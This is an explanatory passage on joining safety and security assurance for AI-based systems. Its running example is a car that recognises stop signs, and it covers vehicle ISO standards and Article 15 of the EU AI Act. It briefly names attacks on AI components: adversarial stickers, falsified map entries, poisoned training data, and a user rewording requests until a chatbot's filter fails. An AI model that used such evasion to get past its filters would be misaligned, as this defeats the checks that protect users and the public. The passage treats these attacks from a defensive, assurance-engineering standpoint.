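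Bloomfield and colleagues start with an existing safety case and work out how security would change it, and they call the result security-informed safety. Their example is a simple case for a device such as a smart sensor or a pump that delivers drugs to a patient. Its main claim is that the deployed device delivers its service properly, now and in future. Smaller claims cover the configuration, the users' training and the supply chain. Considering attackers leaves the hazards the same but may change their likelihood.

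Bloomfield and colleagues add claims that the device keeps information confidential and that nobody can use it to attack itself or other systems. The claim about the future must cover malicious events as well as benign ones. The claim that the delivered device matches the one evaluators examined becomes much more important, because someone might tamper with it in transit. The evidence also becomes doubtful, because an attacker could compromise a testing tool so that it omits findings. They conclude that a significant portion of the case has to deal with security explicitly. Their example is only an outline, so it does not show whether a joint case costs less than two separate ones.

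They also divide the broad claim "the system is safe and secure" into issues of security only, safety only, and both. For the stop-sign car, stickers and a falsified map are issues of both, so the two teams most need to work together on them. Theft of the recogniser's weights also becomes an issue of both if the thief uses the weights to design stickers.

Qi and colleagues do not prescribe a format, but they insist that risk management must name both safety and security. Their best evidence is that medical device makers in the United States already had to manage risks, yet the Food and Drug Administration issued guidance in 2014 to make sure they considered cybersecurity, and legislation made this a requirement in 2022. The researchers also searched the technical report on one of Meta's Llama language models and found 299 matches for "safety" but only five for "security". This is weaker evidence,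 since a report can discuss attacks under the heading of safety.

Later researchers looked for a way to connect the cases while keeping them separate. Johnson, Kelly and Gheraibia (2020) argue that engineers lack a systematic way to reason about how safety and security fit together, and present the Safety-Security Assurance Framework (SSAF). *Managing Complexity and Uncertainty of System Safety and Cyber Security using SSAF* calls the approach "independent co-assurance". The safety and security teams keep their own models and processes and exchange information at agreed times. When one team learns something new, both work out how it affects their claims. This suits the stop-sign car, whose maker probably already has a department for each, but it works only if somebody has identified what information the teams need to exchange.

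Software may help to find that information. Guerra, Castiglione and Lupu (2025), in *Automated Identification of Safety-Critical Attacks against CPS*, present a framework for finding attacks that threaten the safety of cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment. The framework also produces fragments of an assurance case, with the aim of showing that safety properties still hold when the system is under attack or an intruder controls part of it. For the car, a similar analysis would start from the property "the car stops before the line" and search for combinations that make it false, such as a deleted map entry and a sticker.

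Whichever format the maker chooses, the safety and security teams should each be able to see every assumption the other relies on. For example, the safety team may use accident data to justify assuming that the camera and map are independent, while the security team may know that they are not.

### What the vehicle standards cover

The international standards for road vehicles divide the work mainly by what causes the harm.

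| Standard | Cause of harm | Main evidence | Example in the stop-sign car |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Malfunctions of electronics and software | Hazard analysis, safety requirements, checks at each step of the design, hardware failure rates and a safety case | A faulty memory chip erases the detected sign |
| ISO 21448 | A function that works as designed but is not good enough, or foreseeable misuse | Analysis of the conditions that trigger failures, tests in known dangerous scenarios and a search for unknown ones | The camera misses a sign in snow |
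| ISO/SAE 21434 | Attacks | Threat analysis, ratings of how feasible each attack is, security tests, a security case and continued monitoring | An intruder deletes a sign from the map |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Errors of AI components that affect safety | Requirements for the model and its data, tests of the model, an assurance argument and monitoring in use | The training pictures contain too few snowy signs |

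Under ISO 26262, engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where it could happen, and how well people could avoid it. These ratings give the hazard a level from A to D, with stricter methods required as the level rises toward D. ISO 21448 deals with failures in which no part has broken. Engineers using it try to identify unknown dangerous scenarios and then make the known ones acceptably rare. ISO 21448 also covers situations where a driver trusts the camera so much that he stops watching the road.

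ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, connects the safety standards ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 to machine learning. A failure to recognize a snow-covered sign can therefore come under ISO 21448 because the function is inadequate, and under ISO/PAS 8800 because the training data caused the inadequacy. The manufacturer can use the same winter tests for both.

A malicious sticker on a road sign is harder to assign to a standard. The person who puts it there is an attacker, which suggests ISO/SAE 21434, but he doesn't touch the car's electronics or networks. A security team that thinks of attacks as computer break-ins may therefore leave him out of its threat analysis, and the safety team may leave him out because he is malicious. The maker should make one team responsible for stickers and ask the other to review the result.

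### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Article 15 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) requires high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and deals with errors and attacks in separate paragraphs. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in a system or its surroundings. According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers may achieve robustness through "technical redundancy solutions", such as backups.

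Paragraph 5 requires systems to resist unauthorised third parties who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use, outputs or performance. Security measures must address poisoned training data and adversarial examples where appropriate. The Act mentions redundancy only in the paragraph on errors, which is consistent with the arithmetic for the camera and the map. The phrase "unauthorised third parties" fits someone who puts stickers on a sign better than it fits a customer with a valid account who rewords a request until a chatbot's filter fails.

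Providers must state their system's accuracy and how they measured it in the instructions for use. Their technical documentation must include signed test reports and describe the cybersecurity measures. Article 15 sets no failure rate and does not require an assurance case, so a provider has to justify the level it considers "appropriate".

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), published on 24 July 2026, amended the AI Act. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives the dates on which the high-risk requirements, including Article 15, now apply.

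| High-risk systems | Requirements apply from |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as safety components in managing road traffic | 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) |
| Products under the EU product laws listed in Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

An Annex III system on the market before the requirements apply to it must meet them only if somebody substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. The European Commission expects the main stages to be complete by 2 August 2028, according to its *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

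Article 15 does not apply directly to the stop-sign car, because vehicle-approval laws are in Section B of Annex I and only the few provisions that Article 2(2) names apply to products under that section. Instead, the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes technical rules for vehicles. The Omnibus also moved machinery to Section B. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* explains that the Commission must write the relevant AI requirements into the machinery rules, with effect from 2 August 2028.

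A learned system that controls the traffic lights at the same junction could come under Article 15 directly, as a safety component in managing road traffic. The Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component to systems intended to prevent or reduce risks to people or property. Software that only shortens queues would not have that purpose. According to Orrick, however, a system still qualifies if its failure would endanger people's health or safety. On that reading, the queue-shortening software would qualify if a failure could make it show green in two crossing directions.

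The Omnibus cites delays in preparing technical standards as one reason for changing the Act. It also requires the Commission to request standards that cover the Act and existing product laws together, so that a provider can follow a single set. The provider of the traffic lights would still need different evidence for each paragraph. Failure records from similar junctions could support a claim about errors, but for paragraph 5 the provider would need testers to try to turn the lights green.
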